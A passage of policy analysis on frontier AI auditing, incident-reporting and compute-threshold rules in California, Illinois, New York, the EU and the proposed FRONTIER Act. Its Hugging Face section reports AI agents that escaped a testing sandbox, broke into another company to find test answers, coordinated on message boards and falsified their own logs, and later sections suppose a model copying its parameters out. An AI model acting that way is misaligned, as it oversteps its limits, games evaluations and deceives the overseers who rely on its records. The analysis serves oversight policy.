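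The supply of auditors may limit outside assessment more than money does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on auditing standards, quotes a letter in which four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The groups were opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and set standards for their conduct, but the lack of such standards is also a good argument for the bill.

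California Governor Newsom signed both bills in September 2026 and has ordered agencies to implement them quickly. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations. The July version of the bill gave the state until July 2027 to set up the commission that would write the standards. *Trust but Verify*, published in November, still lists a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem among California's needs.

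CIO Dive reports that many businesses already pay outside firms for voluntary audits of their AI systems. That is some evidence of a market for AI audits, but a firm that can check a hiring tool for bias can't necessarily tell whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen.

### Following the plan and having a good plan

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release, and it spends $50 on computing for each test. The auditor checks that the test took place, that staff recorded the score and that the right executive approved the release. An assessor of adequacy judges whether $50 was enough to bring out the model's full ability and whether the passing score was too generous. Judging adequacy requires people who know both biology and machine learning, who are in short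 supply.

Assessors also need a standard for what counts as adequate. The FRONTIER Act's test weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so two competent assessors could agree on the risk and still reach opposite conclusions because they value the benefits differently. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

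SB 813 would give California two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard tests whether a system meets state law, and any registered auditor could apply it. An advanced safety standard tests whether the system goes well beyond the law, and is meant for the independent verification organisations, a more qualified class of auditor. Failure to meet either standard would not by itself make a company liable. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, which involve fewer fields, though these still range from virology to cybersecurity.

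The two kinds of examination differ less when the law imposes substantive requirements. For example, an auditor checking compliance with a duty to take reasonable care has to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

### Audit duties in California and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have worked that way. It would have required developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 to check their compliance with duties that included taking reasonable care against critical harms. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Lawfare, he objected to a blanket restriction on all uses of frontier AI and thought the bill was poorly matched to the pace of the technology. Those objections concern the whole bill more than its audits.

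An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual audits from 2030, with the results going to the state attorney general. The auditors would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. Legislators removed the requirement in 2025 in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On outside assessment, the law now requires developers only to disclose whether and how outside evaluators were involved, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. Legislators also removed audit clauses from California bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots, and by July 2026 the state had not enacted any bill requiring an independent AI audit.

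Newsom's position has since changed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. His administration's November review then proposed mandatory independent testing.

Illinois enacted the annual audit requirement that California dropped. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material departure, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Companies below the revenue threshold are exempt, regardless of how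 dangerous their models are.

### The EU code and its exemptions

The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than the AI Act on outside evaluation. A company that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests.

The code exempts a company from outside tests in two cases. The first is when its new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risk is known to be acceptable. The second is when the company looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

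The first exemption saves scarce evaluators for models that might pose new dangers, although the company makes the comparison itself. The second reflects the limited supply of evaluators but is harder to defend, because it lets a company release a model without outside tests just when the model's abilities exceed what evaluators can test. The code also has evaluators test only the model, so it leaves open who outside the company, apart from the European Commission, judges the company's wider safety plan.

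### Two levels in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act separates the two kinds of examination by company size. Every large frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the audit would indirectly check whether the company meets those requirements. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally.

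The bill's sponsors first proposed a lower threshold. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large frontier developers to undergo both kinds of examination twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By July, the sponsors had limited the judgment of adequacy to developers in the top tier.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, along with a plan for keeping its methods current. It could subcontract specialised work, such as biology tests, but would remain responsible for the result. Each assessment would then follow a fixed sequence:

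1. The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

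A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. The department's regulations might make some corrections compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model.

The bill would also give an IVO a strong reason to record every doubt. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. Injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Recording every doubt is better than staying silent, but an official who reads 60 recommendations may overlook the two important ones.

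### Who chooses the assessor

A developer that hires its own assessor can choose a lenient one. To counter this, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have evaluators publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Evaluators could publish any concerns, including about how the developer had treated them, but would have to protect trade secrets. The framework also suggests exploring a licensing system, and government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

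The draft bill that leaked in October kept the outside evaluators but let them certify their own qualifications. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the bill had no licensing and did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. If the department wanted to block a model, a federal court would decide the case without deferring to the evaluators' findings. Those findings would therefore have little legal effect, and evaluators would face no penalty for being lenient.

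Evidence from another industry supports Bullock's concern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not, and the factories cut their pollution.

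The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgment about an AI company's safeguards. But under the FRONTIER Act, the department could do a version of the repeat check by ordering a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

AB 1, the California bill of December 2026, would go further and take the choice away from the developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" in companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. An evaluator who is always there can notice when a company gradually retrains an internal model or gives it new permissions, which a review every six months might miss. But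 evaluators may come to share the views of the people they sit beside, or hope to work for them. To reduce that risk, the state could rotate its evaluators and bar them from joining the company for a few years afterward.

| Scheme | Who must submit | What the outsider judges | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models | Compliance with the law, including reasonable care | Developer |
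| SB 53, earlier version | Large developers, from 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | Compliance with the law | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, for models with systemic risk | The model's risks | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | Developer |
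| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers | Adequacy of safeguards | Developer, from licensed bodies |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Developers the draft covers | Catastrophic risk from models and practices | Developer, from self-certified evaluators |
| AB 1 | Large developers | Independent oversight from inside the company | State |

These schemes would cover different companies. Of the three invented companies described earlier, Illinois would require an audit only of the retailer, and the FRONTIER Act would require one only of the laboratory. AB 1 would place evaluators in the laboratory and the technology giant, and also in the retailer if the $150 million it spends on AI counts as frontier research.

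### A low threshold or a high one

The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for continuing assessment works out at about $3.3 billion a year, 33 times AB 1's threshold for embedded evaluators.

One argument for a low threshold is that a small company with a dangerous model may have nobody on staff who can test for weapons-related abilities, so an outside assessor could find more there than at a laboratory with a large safety team. Requiring more developers to be assessed would also create demand for assessors. If the law covers only five developers, few people will train for the work and the auditing business will stay small.

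However, it takes time for the number of experts to grow to meet demand. Suppose 200 people can judge a frontier developer's safeguards and each developer needs a team of ten, so they can properly assess 20 developers. If the law covers 60, either each developer gets only three or four of these experts, or 40 developers get assessors who don't know the field. Those assessors would probably use checklists, and a developer that completed one could tell customers that an independent expert had approved its safety.

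Legislators have mostly dealt with shortages by giving companies time to comply. Illinois gives them until 2028. The FRONTIER Act starts the duty one year after the department first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. That protects developers from an impossible requirement, but one IVO with room for one client would be enough to start the one-year period for every developer. The bill also asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Congress could use those reports to decide when to extend continuing assessment to smaller companies.

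For now, the case for a high threshold is strong for assessments of whether a company's plan is adequate, but much weaker for audits of whether the company follows it. An annual compliance audit costing $320,000 would take 0.3 percent of the research budget of a company just above AB 1's spending threshold. General auditors could do much of the work with a few specialists. But a company can pass such an audit with a poor plan, so extending audits to smaller companies is worthwhile only where the law sets minimum standards for the plan.

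### Triggers other than size

Some events are better evidence than a company's budget that it needs outside scrutiny. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. An IVO would also have to issue a supplemental report within seven days if it concluded that new information, unexpected abilities or changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

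These powers apply only to very large developers. If a smaller company lost control of a model, it would have to report the incident, but the department couldn't order an IVO assessment under these provisions. Extending the power to every frontier developer would cost little. If five out of 100 smaller developers had an incident or another worrying event, and each review took ten people four weeks, the reviews would cost $2 million in total. Continuing assessment of all 100, at $5 million each, would cost $500 million a year.

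Each trigger has its own weakness:

- **A worrying test result.** A high score on a cheap weapons test could bring in outside evaluators before release. But, as with any capability threshold, a company that runs the test itself can avoid the trigger by testing badly.
- **A major change to a model.** Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification, which looks at deployment, a large gain in ability from further training might not count.
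- **A past incident.** An incident is strong evidence that safeguards failed, but the assessment comes after the harm, and the prospect of one gives a company another reason to keep quiet.

All three depend partly on what the company finds and reports. A regulator could also select a few smaller developers at random each year, as tax authorities do with returns, so that a company couldn't avoid scrutiny just by failing to look for problems.

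## Which incidents must be reported, and how soon

In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since enacted such requirements, but these cover few events because an event must meet several thresholds to qualify.

### Several thresholds in one duty

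The reporting deadline starts only when the law covers the model, the harm is severe enough or of a kind the law lists, and the developer is sure enough that the event qualifies.

| | Models covered | Harm required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Injury or worse, except when a model deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
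| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 | From a serious cybersecurity breach to a death | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations | None for stolen parameters or loss of control | 72 hours |

The European deadlines depend on severity, according to CSIS, and they also reflect how fast damage can spread. A company that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters out of the company. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The AI Act itself sets no number of days. Act legal's *Serious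 incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

How certain a developer must be that an incident has occurred gets less attention than the deadline but can matter more. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that knows its model broke into another firm's computers, but hasn't decided whether the event fits the definition, can argue that the period hasn't begun. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, which leaves similar room for delay. Under the European code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

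The 24-hour rule in California's SB 53 also has a gap. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, so the event must already meet the definition of such an incident. Suppose thieves steal a model's parameters and the developer learns that they plan an attack next week. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft isn't a critical safety incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone, though most companies would call the police anyway.

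### What the figures of 50 people and $1 billion control

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the definition of catastrophic risk in the American laws. Legislators negotiated the figure of 50. The July 2025 version of SB 53 used 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly, and CSIS found figures between 50 and 100 across the American bills it compared.

Only two of SB 53's four kinds of incident depend on these figures: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and model deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The other two, theft of parameters and loss of control, must cause death or bodily injury, but one injured person is enough.

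This produces some odd results. Suppose a model gives a user expert help with a nerve agent, and the attack kills 30 people. Nobody stole the parameters, the developer never lost control of the model, and the model deceived nobody. The death toll is below the threshold of 50, so on a literal reading the developer has nothing to report. A state lawyer could answer that a risk of hundreds of deaths had materialised, even though only 30 people died. The duty to report is much clearer if a model escapes its developer's control and one person breaks an arm as a result.

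SB 53's $1 billion threshold counts only damage to property or loss of it. The law includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count. If a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of equipment and data and cost its victims $1.3 billion in lost sales, it would pass the threshold only if a court treated the lost sales as lost property.

The FRONTIER Act keeps both figures in its definition of catastrophic risk but relies on them less. According to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office, unauthorised access to parameters and loss of control count as incidents even if no one is injured. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from their models, so a large developer would probably have to report something after the nerve-agent attack. The European definition uses neither figure, and a single death is enough for an incident to qualify.

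California's AB 1 would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The change would also affect incidents in which nobody is hurt. If a model deceived its developer, the developer would have to decide whether the incident showed an increased risk of one serious injury, which is much easier to show than an increased risk of 50.

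### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) traces the agents to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released.

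OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no general access to the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

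Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited. When KQED reported on the attack in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

OpenAI informed the public about the hack, and a spokesperson said the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also told the European AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). California did not require a report. Mission Local reports that on 10 August an official of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53.

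More details emerged over the following weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the models had coordinated through message boards. Late that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

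### Why California did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require more actual harm to people or property than the attack caused. The fourth, deception, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows increased catastrophic risk.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or a real attack on an outside company. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that any deception had occurred, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified logs are strong evidence that some had, but that evidence appeared about two weeks after the state official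 gave his answer.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack that did limited damage to be far from one that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property. A prosecutor could reply that SB 53 names unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe, and that these models had just carried one out. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, and a duty to file a page or two should not depend on such a disputable question.

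McCandlish, of Anthropic, blames the 10^26 threshold. He would be right if both of OpenAI's models fell below it, but OpenAI has not published their training compute. The state's comments suggest that the reason is instead how the law defines an incident. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

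In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting. The governor's summary of the review refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The summary does not attribute the gap in incident reporting to the compute threshold.

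The two explanations are compatible, and either would be enough to exempt the incident. If California only lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, OpenAI could still argue that the attack didn't meet the definition. If the state only changed the definition, a developer could still avoid reporting an attack by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. AB 1 would change both the threshold and the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

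State Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill would have made developers report autonomous behaviour or a failure of controls that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. But it would also have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lawyers could have disputed whether the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk.

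### One near miss under four regimes

Suppose a large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the United States and Europe. The company also uses the model internally to write code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer finds that the model copied its own parameters to a rented server over the weekend. She deletes the copy. No outsider opened it, nobody was harmed, and the model did nothing to conceal the copying.

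California requires no incident report, because the copying injured nobody and involved no deception. New York uses the same definition, so it requires no report either. California might still learn of the event if the company mentions it in its next confidential summary of risks from internal use.

Under the European code, the copying counts as a cybersecurity breach, and the company has until Saturday 6 March to report it. The company could argue that a breach it reversed so quickly was not serious. If the FRONTIER Act were in force and its reporting period ran from discovery, the report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.

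Small changes to the facts give different answers:

| Change | California and New York | EU code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No report | 5 days | 72 hours |
| The model deletes the log entries that recorded the copying | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 5 days | 72 hours |
| The copy disables a factory alarm and a worker breaks an arm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 5 days | 72 hours |
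| The model's training took 8 × 10^25 operations | No report, even if someone is injured | 5 days | No report |
| The developer has never sold or released the model | No report | Uncertain | 72 hours |

In California and New York, the broken arm changes whether the incident must be reported, although we learn much less about the model from it than from the copying. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but does not require it.

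The EU's AI Act may not require developers to report incidents involving unreleased models, because its Article 55 duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* raises this problem for the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was internal. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act did require a report in that case but might not in future ones. The duty is easier to establish if one of the models involved is already on the market in Europe.

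### The case for reporting near misses

A high reporting threshold can exclude near misses that could help prevent later accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. A law that required reports only after fatal crashes would not have helped, because the United flight landed safely.

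The US aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million reports. NASA removes their names before publishing their accounts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents don't qualify.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. OpenAI's report gave the other firms a reason to look. OpenAI chose to publish, so California's law contributed nothing to this.

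Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers have to report only deaths and enormous losses, a government will learn little that it wouldn't learn from the news. They also consider the deception category circular, because a developer has to report an event only if it showed greater danger, but officials need the report to find out whether it did. They would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security.

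Their proposal is better suited to early warning, but it would cause disputes. A developer can say that it expected its model to try to escape, much as it can deny that the model was being deceptive. A legislator could avoid some of these disputes by listing events that an engineer can confirm from records, such as a model gaining access to an outside computer without permission, parameters leaving the company's control, or a model disabling the software that monitors it. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to stolen parameters but still relies on "loss of control", which Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define precisely.

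### Overload and silence

A low reporting threshold can bury important reports among minor ones. The EU's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018, required organisations to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Britain's data regulator received about 14,000 reports in the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. Of the more than 12,000 it closed, only about 17.5 percent required any action from the organisation, and fewer than one in 200 led to a fine or a formal improvement plan.

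Either side could cite those figures, because the regulator coped with four times as many reports but most of them needed no follow-up. Frontier AI involves far fewer companies, so the number of reports might be manageable. Suppose 20 developers each report 50 near misses a year. If an official spends two hours on each report, the 1,000 reports take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. If each report leads to a 40-hour investigation, the total is 40,000 hours, or about 22 full-time jobs. A state could therefore accept many short notices as long as it investigated only a few.

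The count would be much higher if the law covered every forbidden action that an agent attempts. If a developer's agents perform ten million tasks a day and attempt a forbidden action in one of every 100,000, the developer would have 100 reportable events a day, or 36,500 a year. Attempts that safeguards block are better reported as a monthly total. According to *Trust but Verify*, one of the early choices California has to make is how to sort incoming information about incidents.

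Underreporting may be the more serious problem. A company can't report incidents it doesn't notice, and a reporting duty gives it a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies will do fewer of them or do them badly. Minimum standards for monitoring would reduce the incentive not to look, as would making the fine for failing to report much larger than the cost of reporting.

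Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack after the company made it public. To reassure developers, the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

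Legislators could borrow from aviation and waive some penalties for honest mistakes that a company reports promptly. A full waiver would go too far. A pilot who reports an error has usually risked his own life by making it, whereas a developer could save money on security and then avoid the penalty by filing a two-page form. A safer rule would bar the state from using the report itself as evidence but let it prove negligence from other records.

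No public count of reports made under SB 53 is available yet. Developers can submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the state must publish annual totals starting on 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A total of zero won't show whether companies are complying, because it could mean that no incident met the definition, that companies noticed none or that they didn't report those they noticed. The total will be more informative if the state also publishes how many reports it received about events below the threshold.

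### How soon a useful report can arrive

A report filed by any of these deadlines would not have given a full account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI linked its models to the attack by 21 July, so a 72-hour period would have ended by 24 July and a 15-day period by 5 August. The investigation that described the falsified logs was published in late August. A quick report can alert officials and perhaps other victims, but it can't explain much about what happened.

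A law can ask for a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where a full report would distract engineers who are still containing the damage. They would reserve the fastest deadlines for the few incidents that need an immediate response and let companies report many others periodically. Under the European code, developers already report in stages. They update their first report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and file a final one within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

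A report's contents matter as much as its timing. SB 53's short report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, but a regulator reading one about the Hugging Face incident would not learn how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape or whether there had been earlier warnings. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a company must keep. If a company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, an investigator who arrives on day 40 has little to examine.

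Voluntary access is a weak substitute for legal powers to investigate. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator would most want to know both, and would need legal powers to find out.

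### Incidents that no developer reports

Every deadline in these regimes depends on the developer learning what happened. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered it before OpenAI or any regulator did. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission. SB 53 provides for such cases by letting members of the public report incidents to the state. But the emergency office must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public, so it could ignore reports from the people most likely to notice an attack the developer has missed.

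Incidents are harder still to track when they involve models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang describe a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) and adapt its strategy as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might never see its activity, and the model might have been trained with far less than 10^26 operations. The owners of the infected computers would be the first to know. A reporting duty on developers wouldn't cover those owners, so a government that wants to hear about these attacks needs to take reports from victims, hosting companies and security researchers, whatever model was involved.

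## Who may change a threshold, how often and in which direction

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is meant to cover. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the threshold has to fall if the law is to keep covering one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. But the largest training runs also keep growing. A threshold meant to cover only the few largest models has to rise, or it will cover more models every year. Legislators have to choose between these aims before anyone can judge whether a proposed change is an improvement.

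The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose that a threshold of 10^26 operations serves both aims at the end of 2026, and that algorithmic efficiency and the compute used in the largest training run each triple every year.

| End of year | Threshold that keeps covering the same ability | Threshold that keeps covering only the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
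| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

By the end of 2029 the two figures differ by a factor of 729. A law with its threshold still at 10^26 would not cover models that gained the ability with 1/27 of that compute, and it would cover models trained with far less compute than the largest.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons to raise a threshold: a regulator can assess only so many models, and society adapts. For example, defenders can use AI to find and fix the software flaws that an attacker's model would exploit, so an ability that was dangerous in 2026 may be less so in 2029. Adaptation can slow the fall in a danger-based threshold without reversing it. If each year efficiency triples but better defences make it safe to tolerate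 models equivalent to twice as much compute, the threshold should fall by a third each year instead of two thirds.

Current laws and bills differ on whether a threshold should cover the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. The EU AI Act requires its threshold to "reflect the state of the art", which fits the first aim. The federal FRONTIER Act would have an official include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, which fits the second. SB 53 asks for definitions that keep up with technology, science and accepted standards, which could fit either aim.

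### The European Commission's unused power

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. It must first consult experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act but can't change the number. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

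Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty, but it would be hard to enforce because the Commission has wide discretion over when a change is necessary. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall. It also lets the Commission add to the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the Commission could add thresholds as well as move the existing one.

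National governments began asking for a change before the duties applied. In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission planned to brief member states in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

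In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating it.

EU legislators amended the AI Act on 29 May 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's consolidated text, which includes those amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act to change the number, almost two years after France's request.

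The delay has had one benefit. A European threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026, if McCandlish's account of their training compute is right. The Commission could still have classified those models based on their capabilities, but it would have had to justify each classification.

### The advice from outside experts

The paper by Erben, Negele and colleagues comes closest to official technical advice on the subject. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, published it with five other external studies in October 2025. The centre's editors state that the recommendations are the researchers' own and do not represent the Commission's position. Lennart Heim, one of the four researchers who wrote the paper, also co-wrote the defence of compute as a first filter.

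Researchers have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about algorithmic efficiency. The aim is to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The researchers expected the largest training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year, so they would set each new threshold high enough to allow for a doubling before the next review.

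That advice depends on training compute growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. The researchers describe two developments that would undermine the advice. Developers might improve an existing base model through further training that takes little compute, or algorithmic efficiency might begin to improve faster than training runs grow. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing.

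The figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest that both may now be happening, at least in part, which weakens the case for 10^26. The researchers acknowledge that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Their argument for frequent reviews has therefore held up better than the number they proposed.

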